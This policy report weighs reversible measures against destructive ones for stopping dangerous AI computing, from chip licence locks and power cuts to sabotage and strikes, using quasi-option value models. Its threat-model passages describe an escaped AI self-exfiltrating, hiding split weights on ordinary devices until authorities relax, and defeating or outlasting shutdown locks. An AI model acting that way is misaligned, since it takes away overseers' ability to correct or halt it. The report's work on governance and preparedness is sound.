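# Reversible and Destructive Ways to Stop Dangerous AI Computing

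## The decision and what makes a measure reversible

Advanced AI models run on specialised chips in large data centres. A government that believed one of these models was dangerous could try to stop it by withholding a permission that the chips need to work, cutting the electricity, sabotaging the site or bombing it. Some of these measures destroy the machines, while others leave them intact so that officials can switch them on again if the alarm proves false. The difference matters because officials would probably have to act on evidence that fell well short of proof.

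*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, rehearsed a decision of this kind. In each of four runs, officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could tell the players who was behind it. The players wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait, if China was responsible, and to get China's rapid help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was. They could not do both. They learned only a week later, in game time, that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack.

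The players did find a few "no-regret" options, steps that seemed right whoever was to blame. One was to isolate data centres that the attacker might have got into. The label is slightly overstated, because cutting off a data centre costs its owner and customers money even when the suspicion is wrong, and the players were unsure of the wider economic effects of the emergency measures they wanted. But the regret is far smaller if the site can be reconnected the following week than if it has been destroyed.

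Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term "evidence dilemma" for the slower version of this problem that policymakers face outside an emergency. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. In an emergency, officials have only days or hours to resolve the same dilemma. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A reversible measure reduces the harm of acting too early, since officials can undo it once they know more. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open in this way quasi-option value. Reversibility does not help when the danger is real and the measure is too weak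 to stop it.

### Why the chips are a point of control

Policy writers use "AI compute" to mean chips and the data centres that house them. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people. It is detectable, because a large cluster needs a large building and a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a data-centre chip from the US firm Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can stop others using them, if necessary by disconnecting a cable. Regulators can also count chips and measure their speed, and only a few firms can make the advanced ones. An algorithm or a trained model has none of these properties to the same degree, because once it has been published or stolen, further copies cost almost nothing.

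That account dates from early 2024, and the amount of hardware has multiplied since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the stock roughly tripled that year. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. Supply still remained tight, and chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

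Ownership is also concentrated. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies hold just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips lies in a small number of allied countries, so only those governments would have to agree for every new advanced chip to carry some form of control.

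Because of this concentration, an emergency measure against a whole site may hit many customers who have nothing to do with the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent most of their compute from cloud companies that also serve others. But a single developer can also rent a whole site, as Anthropic has agreed to do with the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, owned by its rival xAI. Scarcity also makes destruction harder to recover from, since the owner of ruined chips has to wait for new ones.

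### Three threats

A government might use such measures against an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, against a rival state's AI project, or against a training run it judges too risky to continue.

Loss of control has several definitions. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and humans could regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. They report that experts disagree widely, with some considering such scenarios implausible and others believing they could result in human extinction. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a broader definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, under which control is lost when operators can no longer prevent unintended outcomes or "revert the system to a previous safe state". Interpreted loosely, this definition would include a chatbot that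 gets around one of its guardrails. The narrower definition suits emergencies better, because a misbehaving chatbot would not justify cutting power to a data centre.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, in which many systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise. An accidental incident may end as soon as someone breaks the connection, but an adversarial one may continue.

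A rival state's AI project poses a different problem. The system may obey its operators perfectly, but another government may fear what they will do with it, or that they will later lose control of it. That government has no legal authority over the site, so it cannot send inspectors or enforce a court order, and it can see little of what happens inside. Apart from diplomacy, it can use any controls it built into chips it exported earlier, or resort to sabotage or force and risk retaliation.

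A risky training run has not yet produced the dangerous model. If the developer is a domestic company, officials know where it is and can call the people in charge. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a halted run can usually resume from the last saved copy. The developer mainly loses time, though that may still matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors.

Training a model also takes far more hardware than running one. In training, the developer passes a huge body of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, the weights. Finishing within months takes tens of thousands of chips working together. A finished model needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and calculate its answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* puts the number at perhaps a few dozen chips for a single copy. That is about two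 in every million of the world's 20 million chips. Most AI compute does go to running models, but only because companies run many copies for many users, and an escaped system would have no customers to serve.

This gap can change. Models give better answers when they use more computing on each one, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026) this can take as much computing as a small training run. An escaped system at full strength might therefore need many more than a few dozen chips. But developers also keep compressing capable models until they fit on consumer hardware, which measures against data centres cannot reach. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a rapid shift of computing towards running models would reduce the need for power-hungry data centres and undermine rules based on the size of training runs. Most proposed hardware controls are for training,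 as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, and the distinction between training and running models may become unreliable.

Measures against compute therefore work best against risky training runs, whether at home or in a rival state. They work against an escaped system only while it depends on hardware that officials can find. If one copy is running on a few dozen chips at an unknown address, neither a remote switch nor a bomb can stop it, so it hardly matters which of the two is reversible.

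### From a refused licence to a bomb

Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise et al., 2026) models an AI kill switch on these systems and describes possible versions at each layer of the technology, including hardware. The measures that act on compute are listed below, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

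| Measure | What it does | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a licence | Chips that need regular permission to run stop when the permission lapses | A new permission |
| Slowing the chips | A cap on speed, or on the links between chips, makes large jobs impractical | Lifting the cap |
| Cutting power | The site goes dark once its backup supply runs out | Reconnection, a restart and checks; unsaved work is gone |
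| Sabotage | Someone damages software, cooling, power equipment or the chips themselves | Finding the damage, then repair or replacement |
| Bombing | Explosives destroy the building and the chips, and may kill people | Rebuilding and new chips; nothing undoes the deaths |

The first three measures are locks, which stop chips from working but let someone switch them on again. Sabotage and bombing count as destruction because the owner has to repair or replace something before using the chips again. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since sabotage that only corrupts software may take an afternoon to fix, and a sudden loss of power may damage equipment that nobody meant to harm.

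The table does not rank the measures by how well they work. Chips on sale in 2024 had only some of the parts that a licensing scheme would need. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity at short notice. They also cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A government whose only reversible measure is weak may have to choose between a destructive measure and doing nothing.

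### The four parts of reversibility

A measure can be more or less reversible, depending on how long restoration takes, what it costs, what harm remains afterwards, and whether someone is still able and willing to undo the measure.

Restoration time runs from the decision to undo the measure until the chips work as they did before. For a lock, it could be minutes or days. Restoring a destroyed data centre would require rebuilding it, obtaining new chips and bringing them into service. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to bring newly delivered hardware into service in spring 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Those figures exclude delivery and construction. In 2024, large orders could take months or years to arrive, even for very rich companies, and construction would add more time.

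Restoration cost is the cost of returning to the earlier position. Lifting a lock costs almost nothing, but the time that the chips stood idle can't be recovered, and that loss becomes serious if the lock lasts a year rather than a weekend. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its sister site. A lock on that capacity would waste as much as $40 million of rent a day, not counting the work that the company couldn't do.

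Lasting side effects are harms, such as deaths, retaliation and lost data, that remain after the chips are running again. Reversible measures can cause them too. A regional power cut is technically easy to reverse, but Gruetzemacher warns that it could stop life-support equipment. Export controls can have milder lasting effects. Epoch AI found that after the United States tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official exports to China paused and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed. Those customers may not return to Nvidia even if Washington grants export licences again.

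The last part concerns people more than machines. Somebody has to hold the key, have the authority to use it, and be prepared to take the blame if the danger returns. The shutdown plan can make this easier or harder. Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit breakers, which trip automatically and allow a quick reset, from escalatory measures, which stay in force until officials have verified that the threat is gone. Both might cut the power to the same data centre with the same switch, but the site could be back within hours under a circuit breaker and stay off for months under an escalatory measure.

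Officials who disconnect networks to stop a rogue system may never be able to verify that reconnecting them is safe. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that has split up its weights and hidden the pieces on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system once the authorities relax. Officials could reconnect the networks at any time, but they could not be sure whether doing so would bring the system back. The only certain way to contain it would be to leave the networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment, and either would make the disconnection permanent even though it had broken nothing. Gruetzemacher thinks a government would be unlikely to go that far unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

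## The economics of irreversible decisions

Economists first worked out the value of being able to undo a decision by studying wilderness land. An owner who leaves a valley untouched can still develop it next year, but one who floods it cannot bring it back. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignored this difference and recommended development whenever its benefits, averaged over the possible outcomes, exceeded its costs. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that this method favours development too much, and that an efficient policy will generally restrict development to some degree. Claude Henry reached a closely related result the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*. He used the term "irreversibility effect" to describe how the prospect of learning more favours the choice that one can still change.

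The effect depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and, as the OECD points out, an opportunity to gather new information before the final choice. Almost every decision changes something permanently, so "irreversible" needs a careful definition. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) consider whether the consequences can be remedied. They class the large-scale loss of species as both impossible to reverse and difficult to remedy. A warehouse fire is less serious by this test because rebuilding and insurance can remedy most of the loss.

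### Two periods and a tract of land

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the 1974 argument as a simple model. A planner decides whether to develop a tract of land now and, if not, decides again later. Development is permanent. The planner knows what development will yield in the first period, but not what the land will be worth in the second, whether developed or preserved. In one version the planner learns these values before the second decision, and in the other the planner learns nothing.

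In a hypothetical example, developing the land now yields 10 immediately and 60 later. If the planner preserves it instead, the preserved land will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100 later, with equal odds. The planner can still develop it at that point, which yields 60.

A planner who expects to learn nothing has to compare average values. Preserving the land is worth 50 on average and developing it later is worth 60, so a planner who waited would then develop and get 60. Developing now is worth 70, so the planner should develop now.

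Now suppose the planner will learn the land's true value before the second decision. If it is 100, the planner will keep the land as it is, and if it is 0, the planner will develop it for 60. Preserving the land for now is therefore worth 80, the average of 100 and 60. Developing it now is still worth 70, because the information would come too late to change anything, so the planner should preserve it. The land's average value in its natural state is still 50, and preserving it has become the better choice only because the planner will be able to act on the information.

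Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to a planner who has preserved the land, which here is 80 − 60 = 20. If P is the later value of preserved land and D the later value of developed land, the general formula is

quasi-option value = average of max(P, D) − max(average of P, average of D).

This can never be negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the values can do at least as well, on average, as someone who has to choose beforehand (a consequence of Jensen's inequality). It also does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the planner in the example cares only about averages.

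Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, clarified that quasi-option value is the value of information to a planner who has kept the choice open, which differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. A planner who is still free to develop now gets 80 with the news and 70 without it, so the news is worth 10. A planner who has already committed to preserving the land for now gets 80 with the news but only 60 without it, so the news is worth 20.

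The planner should sometimes develop now even when quasi-option value is positive. If developing now yielded 30 at once instead of 10, it would bring 90 in total, more than the 80 from waiting, although quasi-option value would still be 20. Taking learning into account raises the immediate gain that development must exceed from zero to 20.

The decision also depends on how likely the high value is. With the original numbers, a planner who will learn nothing should preserve the land only if that chance is above 70%, while 25% is enough for a planner who will learn the truth. Quasi-option value peaks at 24 when the chance is 60%, where keeping the land preserved and developing it later look equally good. It falls to 2 when the chance is only 5%, because the news would then rarely change what the planner does.

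The accuracy of the report on the land has a similar effect. If the odds are equal but the report is right only 80% of the time, quasi-option value drops from 20 to 10, and preserving the land is only as good as developing it. A report that is right 60% of the time or less has no value, because the planner would develop the land later regardless of its findings.

Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a wild relative of maize found in a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial, so a successful hybrid could spare farmers from sowing every year. They assume a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit. On their figures, the expected later benefits of development are about $3.1 billion, four times the $0.76 billion from preservation. Quasi-option value is still $328 million, and development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation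 by more than that. The example is partly hypothetical and the probabilities are assumed, so the dollar figure is not a serious estimate of the habitat's worth, but it does show that keeping a choice open can be valuable even when development has much larger expected later benefits.

### Waiting to invest

Companies face a similar problem when they decide whether to build a factory. In finance, a call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, treats the opportunity to invest in the same way, as a firm's right to pay the cost of a project and receive the project in return. Economists call such an opportunity a real option. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the theory to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

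Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built today is worth $1,100, a profit of $300. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, its expected profit is worth $386 today. The option to wait is worth the difference, $86, even after accounting for the first year's lost sales. Pindyck says that investing immediately "kills" this option, so the firm should count its value as part of the cost of the factory. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the firm should build at once, because the sales lost by waiting would be worth more than the chance to avoid a bad investment.

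In practice, news rarely arrives on a single known date. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) derived an explicit formula for the value of the option to wait when a project's value changes continuously. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) later derived the decision rule more simply. A firm can pay a cost, C, at any time for a project whose value, V, changes at random. The firm picks a threshold, T, and invests when V first reaches it. A higher threshold brings a larger profit, T − C, but the firm has to wait longer for it, and a later profit is worth less today.

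Dixit and colleagues show that if V moves in random percentage steps (a process called geometric Brownian motion), the firm should multiply the future profit by (V/T)^b to get its expected value today. The number b measures how quickly waiting eats into the profit. Raising the threshold by 1% adds 0.01 × T to the profit, but reduces what each dollar of profit is worth today by about b per cent. At the best threshold these two effects cancel out, so T = b(T − C), or

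T = C × b/(b − 1).

The firm should therefore invest only when the project is worth more than its cost by the factor b/(b − 1). The value of b is the positive solution of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0,

where r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility of the project's value, and δ is the payout, meaning the yearly return that the firm misses while it waits, as a share of the project's value.

With an interest rate of 4%, a payout of 4% and volatility of 20%, the equation reduces to b² − b − 2 = 0, so b is 2 and the threshold is twice the cost. The firm should wait even if the project is worth 1.9 times its cost. If the payout is 20% instead, the equation becomes b² − 9b − 2 = 0, so b is about 9.2 and the firm should invest once the project is worth about 1.12 times its cost. The table adds two other levels of volatility.

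| Interest rate | Payout lost by waiting | Volatility | b | Threshold as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.4 | 1.42 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.4 | 3.73 |
| 4% | 20% | 20% | 9.2 | 1.12 |

More uncertainty raises the threshold for investing, while a costlier delay lowers it towards the ordinary rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs. Pindyck likewise concludes from the factory example that irreversibility should affect a firm's decision less when the firm has less time and loses more by waiting. The directions of these effects are more reliable than the exact multiples. The formula assumes that the project's value moves smoothly and that the firm can act at any moment, so it is only a rough guide when a single piece of news could settle that value overnight.

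### Whether the two option values are the same

Economists disagreed for some years about whether quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value were the same thing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they were, because the option to postpone is valuable only because decision makers learn something by waiting, and the information is valuable only because they can postpone. Fisher put the land model's benefits into the Dixit–Pindyck formula, cancelled the terms that appeared on both sides, and got the formula for quasi-option value. If Fisher was right, environmental economists could use results from the much larger literature on investment.

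Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof. The two values use different points of comparison. In the land example, quasi-option value is the value of waiting with news minus the value of waiting without it, or 80 − 60 = 20. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the best the planner can do when waiting is possible minus the best when the choice is now or never, or 80 − 70 = 10. The gap of 10 between the two values is what the planner would lose by waiting and learning nothing. Mensink and Requate split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the value of information, which is quasi-option value, and the value of postponement alone, which here is −10.

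Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, thought that each side had considered only one case. Fisher had implicitly assumed a planner who would wait even if no news were expected, for whom the two values can coincide. Mensink and Requate had looked at one who would go ahead at once in that situation, for whom the values differ. Fisher conceded the point in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). In that paper's larger version of the widget factory example, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 173 and the quasi-option value is 227.

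The dispute has little effect on what anyone should do, because both values lead to the same decision if the planner applies them correctly. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) sets out the two rules. Under the first, the planner should wait if the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, and in the example it is 10. Under the second, the planner should add quasi-option value to what Traeger calls the simple option value, and wait if the total exceeds the gain from developing now rather than never. The simple option value is the gain from developing later without having learned anything, rather than never developing, which is 10 in the example (60 against 50). Adding the quasi-option value of 20 gives 30 in favour of waiting, against 20 for developing now (70 against 50). If the planner left out the simple option value, the two choices would wrongly appear equal.

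Traeger considers the Dixit–Pindyck value the more straightforward guide to a decision, and quasi-option value the better one for seeing what is at stake. The 2015 paper finds quasi-option value of only limited use in applied work. But quasi-option value has one clear advantage for judging how much an investigation is worth, because it separates the benefit of learning from the cost of delay.

### When learning does not favour flexibility

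The 1974 result holds for all-or-nothing choices and for choices whose benefits rise in proportion to their size. Many choices are matters of degree whose benefits don't rise proportionally. Larry Epstein studied these in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) and found that the prospect of learning can favor either a larger or a smaller first step.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain Epstein's test for how better information changes a first choice. The test takes the best result the decision maker can expect in the later period, given the first choice and the odds implied by the news, and measures how much that result would improve if the first choice were slightly larger. If this marginal improvement is a concave function of the odds, meaning that it is at least as high for average odds as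 it is on average across the possible odds, better information leads to a first choice that is smaller or unchanged. If the function is convex, better information leads to one that is larger or unchanged. The test does not consider whether the first choice is reversible, so it does not guarantee that better information leads to the more flexible choice.

One of Epstein's examples is a person who spreads a fixed amount of wealth over three periods and will learn, before the second decision, what return the remaining savings will earn. Saving is the flexible choice, because the person can spend savings later but cannot recover money already spent. Expecting this news leads someone who doesn't mind uneven spending to save more, to have money available if the return is high. But it may lead someone who strongly prefers steady spending to make the less flexible choice and save less. The news will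 help that person divide the remaining money better between the later periods, which makes those periods better off, so the person spends more today to even things out.

Narain and colleagues accept this example as a real exception, though they consider it a special case. Their simulations suggest that the cause is a desire for steady spending rather than a dislike of risk. Charles Kolstad had likewise argued in 1996 that the irreversibility effect can be separated from risk aversion. Narain and colleagues reject another of Epstein's apparent exceptions, in which a firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product. The prospect of learning can lead the firm to buy either more machinery or less, but they reply that the more flexible choice also varies. If workers can easily replace machines, a small stock of machinery lets the firm vary its output more, and if they cannot, a large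 stock does. This reply is reasonable, but it works only if flexibility means the range of output the firm can produce. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives a condition that is easier to apply: the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision maker's flexibility increases.

The land model also assumes that new information arrives whatever the planner does. Fisher and Hanemann consider this appropriate for wild plants, since researchers can study a plant's properties without anyone building on its habitat. The assumption would not suit an oil company that can learn what is underground only by drilling. If acting is the only way to learn, the prospect of learning may instead favour a small first step.

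### When waiting is irreversible too

In the land example, only one of the two choices is permanent. Pollution often reverses the roles, so that acting can be undone but doing nothing may be permanent. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake that receives sewage. If the authorities treat the sewage and later learn that the lake was never in danger, they can stop. If they do nothing and the lake passes a critical point, cleaning the water may not bring back the trout, because another species may have taken their place.

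Fisher and Hanemann handle such cases with a more general formula. They calculate how much later information would be worth after each choice, then take the difference. In the land example, information was worth 20 to a planner who had preserved the land and nothing to one who had developed it, so the whole 20 counted in favour of preservation. When the planner can still react to new information after either choice, the difference is smaller and can be negative.

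Now suppose the decision to develop the same land is partly reversible, because the planner can restore the land to its natural state for 10. A planner who develops now and then learns that the natural land is worth 100 will restore it and get 90. If it is worth 0, the planner will leave it developed and get 60. With the immediate gain of 10, developing now is worth 85 on average, compared with 80 for preserving. Information is now worth 15 to a planner who has developed, so the premium for preserving falls from 20 to 5. This equals the expected cost of restoration, since the planner would pay 10 half of the time. The premium rises with the cost of restoration until that cost reaches 40. Above 40, restoration is never worthwhile, so development is permanent in practice and the premium stays at 20. Preserving the land is the better choice only if restoration would cost more than 20.

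Climate policy is the best-known case in which acting and waiting are both hard to undo. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before the science is complete. But a country can't recover the money it spends on cleaner power plants if warming turns out to be milder than feared, which is a reason to wait. Kolstad studied both kinds of irreversibility in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996). Because they have opposite effects, the prospect of learning more can justify either more or less action today.

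Alistair and David Ulph reached a similar conclusion in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997). They showed that the conditions behind the earlier results do not fit global warming, and that there is no general reason to expect the prospect of learning more later to favour deeper emissions cuts now. This is partly because past emissions constrain a future government only if it would want to take some of them back. If emitting less from then on would be enough, it would still have all the flexibility it needed. Permanence therefore matters only if someone might later want to reverse a choice and be unable to. A government choosing between locking and destroying chips may face this problem with either choice, because destroyed chips are slow to replace and an AI system that gets past a weak lock may do harm that nobody can undo.

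## A model of the choice between locking and destroying

The reasoning behind the land example also applies to chips. Officials who suspect that an AI system is dangerous must choose between locking its chips and destroying them, and they may learn later whether the danger was real. No published work appears to have set out this choice as a calculation, so the model below is this report's own. Its numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the considerations trade off.

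| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the threat is real | 0.2 |
| H | Harm if nothing stops a real threat | 1,000 or 10,000 |
| V | Later value of the compute | 100 |
| E | Added cost of destruction, such as deaths and retaliation | 50 |
| f | Failure rate of the lock, the chance that it doesn't stop a real threat | 0.2 |
| g | Failure rate of destruction | 0.05 |
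| q | Chance of learning the truth in time | 1 |

Either measure stops the chips for a first period, which costs 10. Officials lift the lock if they learn that the alarm was false. They keep it on if the threat proves real or if they learn nothing, and the owner then loses V. Destruction always costs V and E. The expected costs are therefore

lock = 10 + pfH + pV + (1 − p)(1 − q)V

destruction = 10 + pgH + V + E.

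Subtracting one from the other leaves a simple rule. The lock is better when

p(f − g)H < q(1 − p)V + E.

The left side is the extra expected harm from using the weaker measure. Only the gap between the failure rates matters, because harm that neither measure would prevent is no reason to prefer either.

On the right, q(1 − p)V is the value of the compute that officials save by lifting the lock after a false alarm. This is the quasi-option value, and all of it counts in the lock's favour, because learning that the alarm was false has no value once the chips are destroyed. The last term, E, doesn't depend on learning, since a lock avoids the deaths and retaliation even if nobody ever finds out whether the alarm was false.

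| Expected cost | H = 1,000 | H = 1,000, no learning (q = 0) | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 70 | 150 | 430 |
| Destruction | 170 | 170 | 260 |
| Doing nothing | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |

When H is 1,000, the lock's cost of 70 consists of 10 for the stoppage, 40 for the chance that the lock fails and 20 for compute that stays locked because the threat is real. Doing nothing costs 200, or 220 if the disaster would also make the chips unusable. When H is 10,000, destruction costs less than the lock, because the gap in failure rates at which the two cost the same falls from 0.65 to 0.065, which is below the actual gap of 0.15. Destruction starts to cost less than the lock when H is about 4,300.

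The middle column shows that the lock can be the better choice even when officials will learn nothing and it has no quasi-option value. It still costs 20 less than destruction, because avoiding E saves 50 and the lock's higher failure rate adds only 30.

The best choice also depends on the strength of the evidence. If H is 1,000 and officials will learn the truth, the lock is best when p is between about 1.4% and 60%. Destruction isn't better than doing nothing until p reaches about 17%, so officials can justify a lock on much weaker evidence than a strike would require. But if H is 10,000, destruction becomes better than the lock once p passes 9.4%.

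The formula q(1 − p)V for the value of the news assumes that officials who have learned nothing keep the lock on. That makes sense only if the harm they expect from lifting it, p(1 − f)H, is greater than V. If H is 1,000, p must be above 12.5%. Below that level, they would do better to switch the chips back on, and the formula would overstate the value of the news.

### What the failure rates and the chance of learning depend on

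A real threat may get past a lock because someone bypasses it, or because the AI system has already left the locked site. Only the first kind of failure favours destruction. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward if they are confined to data centres. If they have spread further, it is unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a real threat has already escaped, in which case neither measure can stop it. The lock's failure rate then rises from 20% to 44%, and destruction's from 5% to 33.5%. The gap narrows from 15 percentage points to 10.5, which weakens the case for destroying the chips rather than locking them.

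An AI system that would prefer to keep running doesn't necessarily make f high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this preference doesn't show that the system would resist shutdown, because it would also need available actions that could affect the interruption. If the lock is in hardware the system cannot reach, its motives matter little. A human operator with physical access to the chips may be a greater danger to the lock.

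The chance of learning, q, may also depend on the measure chosen. According to Smith and colleagues, the players in the RAND exercise treated attribution as a key need, and a lock could help provide it. If an attack stops when officials lock one data centre and resumes when they unlock it, they learn something about where the attack comes from. An intact site also preserves logs that a bomb might destroy. The basic model leaves out the measure's effect on q, as the land model did, but Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge that the case for a measure is stronger if it produces useful information.

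### Weakening locks and rebuilt data centres

The basic model gives the lock a single failure rate, but a lock that holds for a weekend may not hold for a year. Suppose a threat that the lock still contains has a 5% chance of getting past it in each further month. With H at 1,000, the lock remains better than destruction if it has to hold for no more than about 19 months. With H at 3,000, that limit falls to less than two months.

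Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which an AI system has escaped its operators' control but still depends on hardware that people can identify. Officials have to apply the lock within that window, but Gruetzemacher doubts that they could quickly verify the threat with high confidence. More time makes them more likely to learn whether the threat is real, but it also gives the system or its operators longer to defeat the lock.

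Fisher and Hanemann treat a decision as irreversible if the people making it expect that reversing it would never be worthwhile, even if reversal is technically possible. A lock that officials would never dare to lift, like the indefinite network shutdown Gruetzemacher imagines, is irreversible by this standard and has a quasi-option value of zero.

The opposite happens if the owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre. Let R be the full cost of rebuilding, including the use lost in the meantime, and suppose it is less than V. After a false alarm, an owner who learns the truth would lose R instead of V. The rule becomes

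p(f − g)H < q(1 − p)R + E.

If R is 40, the premium for the lock falls from 80 to 32, and destruction becomes the cheaper choice once H passes about 2,700 instead of 4,300. News still has value after the strike, since the owner can use it to decide whether to rebuild. Fisher and Hanemann show that when damage is temporary, this remaining value can make the overall effect of learning ambiguous. In this simple version, the effect never favours destruction, because the owner always has to pay to get the compute back.

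But if the owner can rebuild, so can a hostile government. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) discusses Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months, and the attack probably delayed its programme by about six months. A strike on a data centre might likewise have a low failure rate over six months and a high one over five years. The attacker could strike again, but would incur E each time, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question. A lock has a similar weakness, since the chips it preserves form a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that the owner could use at once if the lock ended.

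### Locking first and destroying later

Officials could also lock the chips, investigate, and destroy them only if the threat proves real. Gruetzemacher recommends a similar order for AI systems that work against human control, in which responders contain the system, then eliminate it before relaxing the containment.

Whether this sequence is better than an immediate strike depends on how many real threats get past the lock before the news arrives. Call that early failure rate e, and suppose it is 5%, with the rest of the lock's 20% failure rate coming later. Officials are sure to learn the truth, and they destroy the site whenever the threat is real. The sequence then fails to stop a real threat 9.75% of the time. When H is 10,000, it costs 235, compared with 260 for immediate destruction and 430 for the lock alone. When H is 1,000, it costs about 60, compared with 70 for the lock alone.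 In general, the sequence is better than immediate destruction when

pe(1 − g)H < (1 − p)(V + E).

The factor (1 − p) now multiplies E as well as V, because officials who discover a false alarm can call off the strike and also avoid the deaths and retaliation. When H is 10,000, the sequence is better only if e is below about 6.3%.

A two-step plan contains a real option only if it meets three conditions, which *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, takes from earlier management research: a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a meaningful decision still to make. Here, the government must remain able to destroy the site, the lock must hold during the investigation, and the findings must be capable of changing the decision, because a government that would strike whatever the investigation found gains nothing by waiting.

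The first condition is the hardest to meet against a rival state. A lock would warn the rival that a strike might follow and give it time to move chips, hide copies of the model or strengthen its air defences. If H is 10,000, locking before striking loses its advantage over an immediate strike once this warning raises the strike's failure rate from 5% to about 6.3%. If H is 1,000, officials who have lost surprise can keep the lock on, and the strike stops being worthwhile once its failure rate passes about 10.5%.

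Axelrod and Iliev offer a way to think about this problem. They study when a government should use a secret means of entering an enemy's computers, given that it may not work again. Its "persistence" is the chance that it will still work next year if the government holds it back, and its "stealth" is the chance that it will still work after use. In their example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from one to six. With a persistence of only 10%, the best policy is to use the weapon immediately, however low the stakes. With a persistence of 100%, it pays to wait for stakes of at least four. (They assume that using the weapon halves its chance of survival.)

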